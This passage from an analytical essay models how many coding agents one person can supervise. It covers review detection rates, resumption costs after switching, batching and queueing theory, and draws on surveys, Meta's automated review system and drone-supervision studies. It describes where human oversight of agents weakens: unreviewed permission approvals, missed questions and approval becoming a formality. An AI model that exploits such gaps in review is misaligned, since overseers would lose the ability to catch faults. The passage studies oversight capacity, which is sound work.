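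The same applies to permission clicks. In the survey, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The rate was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is reasonable, but 21% often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. These figures are self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not time anyone.

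Interaction times are comparable only at the same detection rate, meaning the share of faults in the work that the operator finds. Suppose that a review takes up the whole stop and that every further minute gives the same chance of finding any fault that remains. The share found after *t* minutes is then

$$d(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t(d) = \frac{-\ln(1-d)}{r}$$

where *r* describes how quickly this operator finds faults with this interface. If the invented 5-minute stop finds half the faults, *r* is ln 2/5, or about 0.139 per minute. With 20-minute runs, the formula gives:

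| Share of faults found | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 80% | 11.6 minutes | 2.7 |
| 90% | 16.6 minutes | 2.2 |
| 95% | 21.6 minutes | 1.9 |

The agent and the interface are the same in every row. An operator who wants to find nine in ten faults can run about two agents, while one who accepts finding half of them can run five.

Comparing interfaces at the same detection rate can also change which one looks better. Suppose a new summary screen cuts the average stop from 5 minutes to 3, but operators now find 30% of the faults instead of half. Fan-out appears to rise from 5 to 7.7. But on the same curve, operators with the new screen would need 5.8 minutes to find half the faults, which is longer than with the old screen and lowers fan-out to 4.4.

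Real reviewers probably don't follow this curve exactly. Some faults are obvious, and a given reviewer would miss others no matter how long they looked, so a 95% detection rate may be unattainable. A fair comparison also has to count false alarms, since an operator who rejects everything will catch every fault with almost no review time.

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know where the faults are. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, but they did not score how many faults participants found, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which the time people spent looking at faulty code correlated with the number of bugs they found.

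Light review may be harmless if the code has few defects. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly while human review decreased. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

### Tests, summaries and reviewing agents

Automated tests can shorten a review by catching errors before the operator sees the work. Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads about supervising agents, and in one a developer described a script that runs the most relevant test after every edit. If an edit breaks something, the agent gets the test result immediately and can make the repair without stopping. But tests don't show whether the agent built what the operator wanted. One of the 19 developers said he looked for "the gap between my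 intent and the result" when reviewing, because a plan never captures everything he means.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. But 89% also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. Reviewers who have to check each comment against the code may still have to read almost as much.

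The evidence on time saved is mixed. *DeputyDev* reports a 28.82% reduction, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews saved no time. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones. This study comes closest to a comparison at a fixed detection rate, and it shows no gain for serious problems. The paper also cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

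Faster reviews can also lead to more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub Copilot's automated reviewer. Pull requests from people were merged sooner when Copilot had reviewed them, but the projects also received more pull requests, from both people and bots. Maintainers of such projects can therefore spend less time on each review but more time overall.

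Removing the person from some reviews entirely saves more time. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can approve and merge some changes without a human reviewer. For most AI-generated changes, it first checks that the source is eligible and that the change avoids restricted code. A model trained to predict production incidents then scores the risk, and only changes that score below a set threshold continue. Finally, a language model reads the code and must place every change in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes wait briefly before merging so that a person can still reject them.

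The system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. The median time waiting for review and under review was 35% lower than for changes reviewed by people. Reversals were a third as frequent as among other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as frequent. Most of the difference in incidents could arise because the system selects changes that are unlikely to cause one, so the comparison does not show that its language model reviews as well as a person.

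The remaining reviews are the difficult ones. Suppose an operator spends 130 minutes reviewing ten changes: six easy ones that take 5 minutes each and four hard ones that take 25. If a system like Meta's handles all six easy changes, the operator has 60% fewer reviews but saves only 30 minutes, or 23% of the time. The average review rises from 13 minutes to 25, so someone who tracked only the average would conclude that the system had made reviewing slower.

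Individual developers use similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Some in the Reddit threads have one agent check another's work and send it back until the reviewing agent finds nothing wrong. They often choose a reviewing model from a different company, hoping it will catch errors the first model misses. Others divide the review by topic, with one pass for security and another for missing tests, because an agent that reviews everything at once tends to give generic advice. By the time the developer looks, the agents have fixed the obvious mistakes. The developer still has to judge whether the change was worth making, whether it fits the rest of the project, and whether they understand the code well enough to direct the next task.

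### Longer runs leave more to review

Neglect time and interaction time are separate quantities in the fan-out formula, so doubling the length of a run nearly doubles the number of agents one person can manage, provided interaction time stays the same. But an agent that works for longer usually changes more code, which somebody has to review, so interaction time usually grows too.

Changes have grown larger as the use of agents has grown. The median pull request at He and colleagues' company went from 35 lines to 61. At Meta, significant lines per change more than doubled in a year, and Adams and colleagues report that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Jellyfish reports 11,800 lines for an average long turn with little supervision. Reading that many lines at 77 lines per 10 minutes, the limit in the eye-tracking experiment, would take over 25 hours.

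How much this matters depends on how review time grows with the length of the run. The table compares three invented rules that each give a 5-minute stop after a 20-minute run. Under the second rule, a stop takes 1 minute plus 0.2 minutes for every minute of agent work. Under the third, it takes 1 minute plus 0.01 minutes times the square of the run length in minutes, which might happen if the operator had to check how each part of the work affects every other part.

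| Length of run | Fan-out with a constant 5-minute stop | Fan-out if review grows in proportion | Fan-out if review grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 80 minutes | 17 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

Under the second rule, fan-out stays below 6 however long the agent runs, because every minute of agent work takes at least 0.2 minutes of the operator's time. Longer runs save the operator time only by reducing the number of stops, each of which takes a fixed minute. Under the third rule, the best run length is 10 minutes. An agent that runs longer than that on its own reduces the number of agents the operator can supervise, unless the operator stops it earlier.

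No study has established which rule describes agent work. Over half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes difficult to review, which suggests that review time grows with the size of the change but doesn't show how fast. Review time depends on the amount and difficulty of the output, and running time is a poor predictor of both. Some long runs leave little to read, such as when an agent spends three hours waiting for a build, or searches a large project all afternoon and returns a one-line fix.

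Operators can weaken the link by planning more carefully. Developers in the Reddit threads reported that a detailed plan let them leave agents alone for longer and correct them less often. But planning also counts as interaction time. If 10 extra minutes of planning lengthen the run from 20 minutes to 40, and the rest of the stop still takes 5 minutes, fan-out falls from 5 to 40/15 + 1, or about 3.7. To restore it to 5, the operator would have to cut the whole stop, including planning, to 10 minutes.

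## The cost of switching between agents

An operator who returns to an agent after ten minutes with another one has to recover the goal of the session, the state of the work, and the reasons for the choices made so far before answering the agent's question. The time this takes is the resumption cost, which an operator who has been watching the agent avoids because they can answer straight away.

People returning to a task can remember its goal but forget what they have already done. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind?*, shadowed 24 managers, analysts and developers at one company. One of them said that after an interruption he would forget what he had been testing and might test the same thing again. People who work with agents report similar problems. Before testing their supervision tool in a controlled study, Long and colleagues surveyed the 16 participants. Eleven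 said they struggled to recall what they had already accomplished, and 15 said they had difficulty reconstructing the agents' decisions.

When an operator returns to an agent, the reasons for the agent's choices are probably the hardest part to recover, because the operator often never knew them. A programmer returning to their own half-written function can try to remember why they wrote it that way, but an operator returning to an agent after 20 minutes has to read about the choices it made in the meantime.

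### Memory for goals

Psychologists have mostly studied how people lose and recover the goal. In ACT-R, a widely used computer model of human thought, a suspended goal used to stay active indefinitely, so that a person could always retrieve it instantly and without error. Altmann and Trafton (2002) rejected this special treatment and modelled goals like any other memory. As *Interrupting Problem Solving* explains, a goal in their model becomes less active as time passes since the person last used it, and so becomes harder to retrieve. The standard ACT-R equation for this is

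$$B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-d}$$

where *B* is the activation of a memory, *t*ⱼ is the time since its *j*-th use, and *d* is usually 0.5. For a goal that someone has used only once, the sum halves whenever the time away quadruples. An operator who returns after 20 minutes would therefore find the goal half as strong, in this sense, as after 5 minutes. More frequent use raises the sum, which is one reason people rarely forget the task they have worked on all morning.

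Altmann and Trafton also predicted that a person needs time to encode a goal before leaving it and suitable cues in the surroundings to retrieve it later. They tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs while keeping track of several unfinished goals. A simulation based on the model fitted and predicted how people behaved. Mark and colleagues give the example of a cursor blinking after the last typed word, a cue that no longer helps once other windows cover the document. For an operator, a cue might be the last instruction still visible in an agent's terminal.

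Hodgetts and Jones interrupted people who were solving a similar puzzle, the Tower of London. People took longer to retrieve a goal after an interruption, especially when the goal had been suspended for longer or the interruption was more complex. These results suggest that an operator will resume more slowly after a long, difficult review of another agent's work than after answering a permission request. A software project has far more details to recall than a puzzle, so the experiment supports the direction of these effects but doesn't show how many minutes an operator would lose.

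Memory may also be the smaller part of resuming a task. Salvucci (2010), in *On reconstruction of task context after interruption*, argues that in many tasks people rebuild the context from what is in front of them, and objects that theories of resumption have treated it almost exclusively as a matter of memory. His account fits the operator well, since much of the context is new. It also limits how much forgetting can lengthen resumption. Once the operator has forgotten everything, resuming takes as long as reading the record, and a longer absence adds only the time needed to read what the agent has done since.

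### How programmers resume their own work

The best data on how programmers resume interrupted work predate coding agents. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions of 86 programmers and surveyed 414 programmers about how they recover from interruptions. Programmers resumed programming within a minute of an interruption in only 10% of sessions, and they started editing without first navigating to other places in the code in only 7%.

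These figures show that programmers seldom resume exactly where they stopped. They don't show how much of the delay was spent recovering old knowledge, because someone who opens three files before typing may be doing that or working out the next step, and both look the same in a recording. Similarly, if an operator opens a coding agent's session and replies four minutes later, the session log doesn't show how much of that time went to remembering the task and how much to reviewing the agent's work.

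Programmers make switching between tasks easier by writing things down. DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes in several media. Seven of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft Research keep similar notes for their agents, in text files that record decisions and outcomes. One keeps a file for each task with the plan, the attempts so far and the remaining work. Another recovers the state of a session by reading such files without looking at the code, which is fast but depends on the files being accurate.

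### Where the "23 minutes" comes from

Popular articles often say that it takes 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. According to a notice on UC Irvine's website summarising a *Forbes* article, Gloria Mark discovered that it takes over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" on the original task.

Mark gave the figure in a 2006 interview with Gallup. She and her colleagues had shadowed 36 office workers for three days and timed everything they did to the second. The workers returned to 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That average includes only the time away from the task, not the time needed to refocus after returning.

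The 2005 paper, which studied 24 workers, reports a similar average absence of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. While away, the workers worked on an average of 2.26 other things, and a typical stretch of work lasted 11 minutes and 4 seconds before they switched or someone interrupted them. Multiplying the two gives almost exactly 25 minutes, so the other work accounts for nearly the whole absence. The absences varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 55 minutes.

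Another common figure is 15 minutes to get back into "the zone". *Programmer Interrupted* describes this as a number that people toss around, and adds that interviews with programmers produced a similar one. The figure at least estimates the right quantity, but it rests on what programmers believe about themselves.

### Resumption cost in the formula

The resumption cost takes up the operator's time in the same way as the rest of a stop, so it belongs in the denominator:

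$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + R} + 1$$

Here *R* is the average resumption time per stop. If the hypothetical agent runs for 20 minutes, needs 5 minutes of attention, and takes another 3 minutes to get back into, fan-out falls from 5 to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. Mistaking Mark's 23 minutes for the resumption time would give 20/28 + 1, or about 1.7.

Longer stops reduce output by more than they reduce fan-out. With 5-minute stops, a fully occupied operator handles 12 stops an hour and releases 12 pieces of work. With 8-minute stops, the operator releases 7.5 pieces an hour, or 37.5% fewer, while fan-out falls by 30%.

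Switching time should be counted only once. Olsen and Wood treated context switching as one of the four parts of interaction time, so times recorded from a person running several agents already include it. The extra 3 minutes should be added only if the 5 minutes were measured while someone ran a single agent. This is easy to get wrong, because a developer deciding whether to run more agents will probably start by timing one.

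Goodrich's group also added switch costs to its check for mixed teams of robots, so that each robot must be able to run alone while the operator switches to all the others and attends to them. For agent *i*, the condition is

$$NT_i \ge \sum_{j \ne i} (IT_j + R_j)$$

With the invented numbers, three agents pass the check because attending to the other two takes 16 minutes, and each agent can run unattended for 20. Four agents fail because attending to the other three takes 24 minutes. This form of the check is useful because it allows a different switch cost for each agent. The group found that switch costs could be high and differed between tasks.

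### What makes the cost grow

An operator with more agents has more tasks to confuse with one another and handles more other tasks before returning to any particular one. Both should make switching harder, though neither *ParallelPilot* nor the older experiments measured how resumption time changes with the number of agents.

The time away depends mainly on how long each agent runs. In a full timetable, the operator returns to each agent when it stops, so a longer neglect time also gives the operator longer to forget. Suppose that runs lengthen from 20 minutes to 40. If resuming still takes 3 minutes, fan-out rises from 3.5 to 40/8 + 1 = 6. If resuming takes 6 minutes instead, fan-out rises only to 40/11 + 1, or about 4.6. The ACT-R equation suggests that forgetting alone would less than double the resumption time, since most of the decay happens early, but the agent will also have done twice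 as much that the operator hasn't seen.

The workers whom Mark and colleagues shadowed found interruptions about their current project helpful and those about another project far more disruptive. An operator may therefore save time by visiting agents on the same project consecutively. Suppose that four agents work on two projects, two on each, and that a switch takes 1 minute within a project and 4 minutes between projects. With 5-minute stops, a round takes 30 minutes if the operator visits both agents on one project before moving to the other, and 36 minutes if the operator alternates between projects. However, the agents that are quickest to switch between may be working on the same code, which makes conflicting edits more likely.

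### How developers run several agents

*ParallelPilot* gives the fullest account of switching between coding agents, combining interviews from June 2026 with an experiment from August. Seven of the 14 developers interviewed were doctoral research interns. The developers most often ran three sessions at once. They estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several agents, 48.6% with one, and 6.1% without AI.

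All 14 developers described supervising agents as a real burden. Long and colleagues grouped the developers' ways of coping into five practices: planning which tasks can run side by side, isolating them from each other, logging what happened, observing all the agents, and triaging (deciding which agent needs attention). Ten developers arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance. The other four gave each agent a full screen, so checking on one meant leaving another. Developers in both groups missed updates, especially questions and errors, when they turned away from an agent even briefly.

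Long and colleagues built a tool that supports these practices alongside a developer's usual terminals. A planning screen looks for tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger saves each conversation in full and produces a medium-length summary and a one-line status. A dashboard refreshes about every 2.5 seconds. It shows the status of each agent and flags questions, errors, long silences and reports of completion.

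Sixteen developers then worked on two small applications, one with the tool and one without it. Long and colleagues varied the order and the pairing of tool and application across participants. Each application had six tickets (short descriptions of a feature to build), and participants had 20 minutes. Without the tool, they could still open several sessions of GitHub Copilot, ask it for a plan, and keep notes. Fifteen of the 16 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

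| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | yes |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | yes |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | yes |
| Effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 | yes |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 | yes |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | yes |
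| Success in redirecting an agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | no |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | no |

Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with the tool and ran about one more agent at their peak. They also reported less disruption, but there is little evidence that easier switching caused the gains, because Long and colleagues tested the whole tool at once, including the planning screen, and did not time how long anyone took to resume a session. Participants whose ratings of coordination (planning and isolating) improved most also tended to gain most in tickets completed. Better monitoring was linked to how efficient people felt, but the study detected no link with tickets completed. With 16 people these correlations are weak evidence, but they point towards better planning as the source of the extra output.

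The extra agent may also have a simpler explanation. The tool's plan uses three agents by default, a number Long and colleagues chose because of the interviews, and people who had been running about two may have accepted the suggestion. In any case, fan-out depends on how many agents an operator keeps usefully at work on average, not on the peak.

The 63% gain is also larger than the gain for people who could already complete all six tickets without the tool. At most eight participants completed all six both with and without it, and they took 12.43 minutes with the tool instead of 15.87. That is 22% less time, or about 28% more tickets per minute. No one could complete more than six tickets, so the study did not measure how many more people who finished early could have done in the remaining time.

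Each 20-minute block lasted only as long as one run of the hypothetical agent, so no participant could return to a task after an hour away. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the short blocks may underestimate the effort of recovering context. Participants also did not have to review code or merge changes, which is when an operator most needs to know why the agent acted as it did. The experiment therefore left out much of the effort of resuming a task and most of the review time.

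### Why easier tracking did not give more control

Participants noticed much more reliably when an agent needed them, but did not feel significantly better able to redirect it. When an alert shows that a session has stopped, the operator still has to find out what happened, as with the robot alerts that Olsen and Goodrich considered.

Some participants thought they understood the work less well with the dashboard. Two explained that they usually had to reconstruct what an agent was working on each time they visited its session, which refreshed their memory of it. They visited less often with the dashboard, and another participant described the result as "giving up my internal representation." Altmann and Trafton's model predicts this, because in ACT-R every use of a memory strengthens it. When a dashboard lets the operator skip quick visits, the operator also misses the rehearsal they provide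 and has to do some of the skipped reconstruction at the next difficult stop.

A fair test of such a tool would therefore time difficult stops separately. Suppose a dashboard cuts the time to resume after each of nine simple stops from 3 minutes to 1, but raises it from 3 minutes to 10 for one difficult stop. The average still falls from 3 minutes to 1.9, and fan-out rises from 3.5 to 20/6.9 + 1, or about 3.9. An operator who values this gain also has to check that people spend the 10 minutes rather than approve work they don't understand. One participant admitted tending to keep going and ask fewer follow-up questions when the tool displayed the plan.

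### Fatigue

Developers who run several agents often say it is tiring. One of the Microsoft interviewees said waiting used to be a break, but with five or six agents they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." Another said your brain would be "fried quickly" after running concurrent sessions for a while. Long and colleagues also cite Kitano and colleagues (2026), who deployed three research agents side by side for six weeks and reported that the amount of information overwhelmed their overseers.

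These descriptions of how people felt don't show whether an operator's answers get slower or worse during the day, and 20-minute blocks are too short to reveal it. The formula assumes that the operator can work at full capacity indefinitely. If tiredness lengthened the hypothetical 8-minute stop to 10 minutes by the afternoon, fan-out would fall from 3.5 to 3, and an operator who was at full capacity in the morning would fall behind.

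### Batching stops or answering at once

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, recommends letting finished work pile up and reviewing it in one sitting. A developer who runs several agents himself, he says he has never felt more productive or more tired. He offers no measurements, but he thinks reviewing four agents together takes much less effort than checking one, doing something else, and returning with the context no longer fresh in mind.

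How much time batching saves depends on what the operator does between the agents' stops. Suppose an operator is also writing code, four agents stop 15 minutes apart, and each switch takes 3 minutes, whether to an agent or back to the code.

| | Answering at once | Batching all four |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to the agents | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Attending to the agents | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
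| Returning to the operator's own code | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total operator time | 44 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Time agents spend waiting | none | 138 minutes |

Batching saves 9 minutes because the operator returns to their own code once instead of four times. The operator still has to load each agent's context, so Osmani's "5 cold reloads" remain five in a batch. Batching also gives the operator 45 uninterrupted minutes before the batch begins. Answering each agent immediately leaves only 4 minutes of useful coding between stops, which may be too little to accomplish anything.

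Batching adds 138 minutes of agent waiting time. The first agent waits 45 minutes for the batch to begin, and the others wait for the rest of the batch period and then for their turn. This may be acceptable for cheap agents working on tasks with no deadline. An operator who only supervises gains very little from the delay, because they have no other work to return to and still need separate context for every stop.

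Batching can also make each switch harder. In the example, the last agent waits 24 minutes on top of its run time before the operator looks at it, and the first waits 45, so the operator has had longer to forget both. But the operator chooses when to begin a batch, whereas a notification can arrive in the middle of an edit. This leaves time to finish a thought or write a note first, which in Altmann and Trafton's account makes the interrupted goal easier to retrieve.

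Batching saves the most time when several questions come from the same agent. If an agent asks three one-minute questions at different times, and the user needs 3 minutes to get back into the task each time, the questions take 12 minutes, compared with 6 if the agent asks them together. To batch its questions, the agent has to be able to work on something else in the meantime, or make a provisional choice that it can easily reverse.

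The two policies also suit different kinds of stop. A 20-second permission request is poorly suited to batching, since the agent may wait an hour for an answer that needs hardly any context. In her Gallup interview, Mark set aside interruptions of two minutes or less on the assumption, not the finding, that people should be able to reorient after them. Questions about the project the operator already has in mind also take little effort to answer at once. Long reviews of unrelated work are better suited to batching, particularly when the operator has demanding work of their own.

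## Agents waiting in line for one person

The timetable for the five invented agents works only because no two of them need the operator at the same moment. Real agents stop at irregular times. If two stop together, one sits idle until the operator has dealt with the other. At other times all five are working, and the operator's time is wasted. The timetable already keeps the operator busy for the whole hour, so there is no spare time to make up for either loss. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit, which an operator would reach only if the agents stopped in perfect rotation.

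Models that budget the operator's total time but don't track when each agent stops for help have the same limitation. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams in 432 scenarios to find the cheapest mix of developers and agents. Each supervised agent takes some of the developers' monitoring time, and a team is feasible only if the developers have enough of it. A team can have enough monitoring time on average and still leave agents idle when two ask for help at once.

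### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied people supervising simulated military drones. They divided a drone's wait time, which runs from when it needs attention until it is working properly again, into three parts. Interaction wait is the time the operator takes to understand the drone's problem and send a solution. Queue wait is the time a drone waits because the operator is busy with another one. The third part is the time a drone waits because the operator has lost situation awareness and has not realised that it needs attention.

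Interaction wait is already part of interaction time, so their revised formula adds only the other two:

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT_Q + WT_{SA}} + 1$$

Twelve participants, most of them military personnel or officer trainees, each supervised four drones that had to reach and attack targets on schedule. Three used a text table of the schedule, three a graphical timeline, and three a timeline that also recommended ways to relieve busy periods. The last three used software that armed and fired by itself unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement called "management by exception". Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events that required a new plan and one with 13.

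Interaction wait averaged 82 seconds, queue wait 35 seconds, and wait from lost awareness 264 seconds. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The drop was 36% even under management by exception, which should have left few tasks queuing for the operator.

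The recommendations did more harm than good. Participants who received them spent their free moments trying to perfect the schedule and failed to notice drones in trouble. Long queues built up late in the session, when several difficult replans were due at the same time.

With three people per display, the exact percentages mean little. Cummings and Mitchell also measured lost awareness indirectly, using mouse clicks and time stamps. They recorded it whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, so someone who had noticed the problem and was thinking about which drone to select would have counted as unaware. But even if half of the wait attributed to lost awareness were really thinking, the other half would still be the largest of the three waits.

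For coding agents, the third wait is the time a question sits unread in a terminal even though the operator could have answered it. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues missed questions and errors after turning away only briefly. A notification shortens this wait if the agent has stopped with an explicit question, but not if the process hangs without reporting that it has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can also lose awareness when they are less busy, through boredom and complacency. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent requires an up-to-date mental model of what it is doing, and that users often cannot maintain one.

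### One operator and a fixed set of agents

Operations researchers have a standard model for queue wait when a few machines share a repairer. *An Analysis of a Large-Scale Machine Repair Model* (Momčilović and Motaei, 2018) describes it as a finite number of machines that each run for a random time, break down, wait for a free repairer, are repaired and start running again. When one operator supervises several agents, the agents are the machines, the operator is the repairer, a stop is a breakdown, and the operator's attention is the repair.

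The simplest version assumes that run times and stop times are exponential. Short times are then common and long ones rare, and an agent that has already run for 30 minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. Let *N* be the number of agents and *n* the number that are stopped, including the one the operator is attending to. The other *N* − *n* agents each stop once every *NT* minutes on average, so *n* goes up by one at the rate (*N* − *n*)/*NT*. It goes down by one at the rate 1/*IT*, whenever the operator finishes a stop. Over a long period, moves from *n* to *n* + 1 must be as frequent as moves back. If *P*ₙ is the share of time with *n* agents stopped, then

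$$P_{n+1} = (N-n)\,r\,P_n, \qquad r = \frac{IT}{NT}$$

Applying this repeatedly from *n* = 0 expresses every share in terms of *P*₀, the share of time in which no agent is stopped and the operator is idle. The shares add up to 1, which gives

$$P_0 = \frac{1}{\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N} \frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\,r^n}$$

Utilization, the share of the operator's time spent attending to agents, is 1 − *P*₀. The operator handles (1 − *P*₀)/*IT* stops per minute, and (1 − *P*₀)/*r* agents are working on average. An agent's full cycle lasts *N* × *IT*/(1 − *P*₀) on average. The average wait in line is that length minus *NT* and *IT*.

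In the invented example, *r* is 5/20 = 0.25. For five agents the sum is 1 + 1.25 + 1.25 + 0.94 + 0.47 + 0.12, or about 5.02, so the operator is idle about 20% of the time.

| Agents | Utilization | Stops handled per hour | Agents working on average | Average wait in line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4 | 0.8 | none |
| 2 | 38% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1 minute |
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2.2 | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 69% | 8.3 | 2.8 | 4 minutes |
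| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 88% | 10.6 | 3.5 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 97% | 11.6 | 3.9 | 16 minutes |
| 10 | 99% | 11.9 | 4.0 | 25 minutes |

Five agents in perfect rotation produce 12 stops an hour, with four of them working at any time. Irregular timing alone cuts that output by a fifth. An operator can get close to 12 stops an hour by running ten agents, because at least one is then nearly always waiting. But doubling the number of agents adds only 24% to the output and quadruples the wait. The tenth agent adds about one stop every ten hours.

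An operator also can't work at 99% utilization all day. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse, but did not test this limit themselves. In the table, 70% corresponds to four agents. The limit predates coding agents, and nobody has established that it is the same for someone reading code. But any limit below 100% rules out the five agents in perfect rotation.

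The table also shows a weakness in the revised fan-out formula. The formula gives a capacity of 3.7 with the waits for three agents, 2.8 with those for five, and 1.7 with those for ten, although ten agents get more done than five. Queue wait depends on the number of agents in line, so the formula's result partly reflects the size of the team in which the waits were measured. For the invented agents, the result matches the actual number of agents only between three and four. A capacity calculated from waits with four drones is therefore not a reliable estimate for a developer with eight sessions.

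The table leaves out the third wait. Suppose each stop goes unnoticed for 10 minutes on average before it joins the line. Five agents then produce 7.7 stops an hour instead of 9.6, and the operator's utilization falls from 80% to 64%. The operator would have more free time but the agents would get less done, so low utilization is poor evidence that one person is keeping up with their agents.

### Agents that halt and requests that keep coming

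The line in the table stays fairly short because a waiting agent cannot stop again. With ten agents, no agent can have more than nine others ahead of it. Momčilović and Motaei call this a closed system, in which new arrivals become rarer as the line grows. In an open system, requests arrive at the same rate however many are already waiting.

Average waits are much shorter when agents halt than when requests arrive in an open stream. If each stop takes an exponentially distributed time averaging 5 minutes and the operator is busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 6 minutes with five halting agents and about 20 minutes with an open stream. With ten halting agents, the average wait is 25 minutes, while an open stream that kept the operator equally busy would produce an average wait of more than 15 hours.

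Most recent models that apply queueing theory to AI are open, meaning that new requests arrive regardless of the backlog. This suits customer support, the main example in *Learning When to Automate* (2026), where a chatbot passes difficult requests to staff. It also suits a reviewer who receives code from other people's agents. But an open model overestimates the waits for a developer with four sessions, because a session that has stopped sends no more requests until the developer answers it. The developer can turn this closed system into an open one by starting a new agent every time one halts, which removes the upper limit on both the number of agents and the length of the line.

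*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, uses an open queue to decide whether human approval is practical. It compares the average wait for approval with the time in which someone can still undo the action without growing costs. If the wait is longer, the organisation must add operators or change which actions require approval. A request that nobody answers in time counts as refused. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager before the system denies it.

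Automatic refusal keeps an overloaded operator's approval from becoming a formality. But many requests still exceed the wait limit even when the average wait is within it. With the five invented agents, the average wait is 6 minutes, yet 24% of stops involve a wait of more than 10 minutes. One remedy Besanson suggests is a stricter escalation rule, so that requests come earlier, but he acknowledges elsewhere that stricter rules generate more requests and lengthen the queue. The design's evaluation used a synthetic purchasing task, with no human operators.

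### Long reviews and sudden rushes

Real run times are far from exponential, as the Claude Code data show. But if stop times are exponential and agents run independently, the results in the table depend only on the average run time. A few three-hour runs among many short ones would not change the results unless they changed that average.

The lengths of the stops matter much more. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard result for open queues:

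$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot IT$$

Here ρ is utilization and *c*² is the variance of the stop times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every stop takes equally long and 1 if stop times are exponentially distributed. In one of the paper's examples, a task takes a person 1 hour by hand, with little variation. With AI help, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but in 15% of cases misses an error that returns later as a long repair. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a new task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI. AI help shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because a person working by hand is then close to overload and any saving in average time is valuable. The paper calculates these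 figures and does not test them on workers.

The same effect appears with a fixed set of agents. If runs are exponential but stops can follow any pattern, the idle share becomes

$$P_0 = \left[1 + N r \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \binom{N-1}{n} \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{g(i/NT)} - 1\right)\right]^{-1}$$

where *g*(*s*) is the average of *e*^(−*sT*) over the stop times *T*. The table applies it to five agents, using the earlier invented mix of 15 permission clicks, three design questions and two 40-minute reviews as the most uneven case.

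| Stop times, all averaging 5 minutes | Stops handled per hour | Agents working on average | Average wait in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 minutes each | 10.2 | 3.4 | 5 minutes |
| Exponential | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6 minutes |
| Clicks, questions and long reviews | 8.4 | 2.8 | 11 minutes |

With the realistic mix, the five agents get about as much done as four do with exponential stops. An agent that is working when a 40-minute review starts has an 86% chance of stopping before the review ends.

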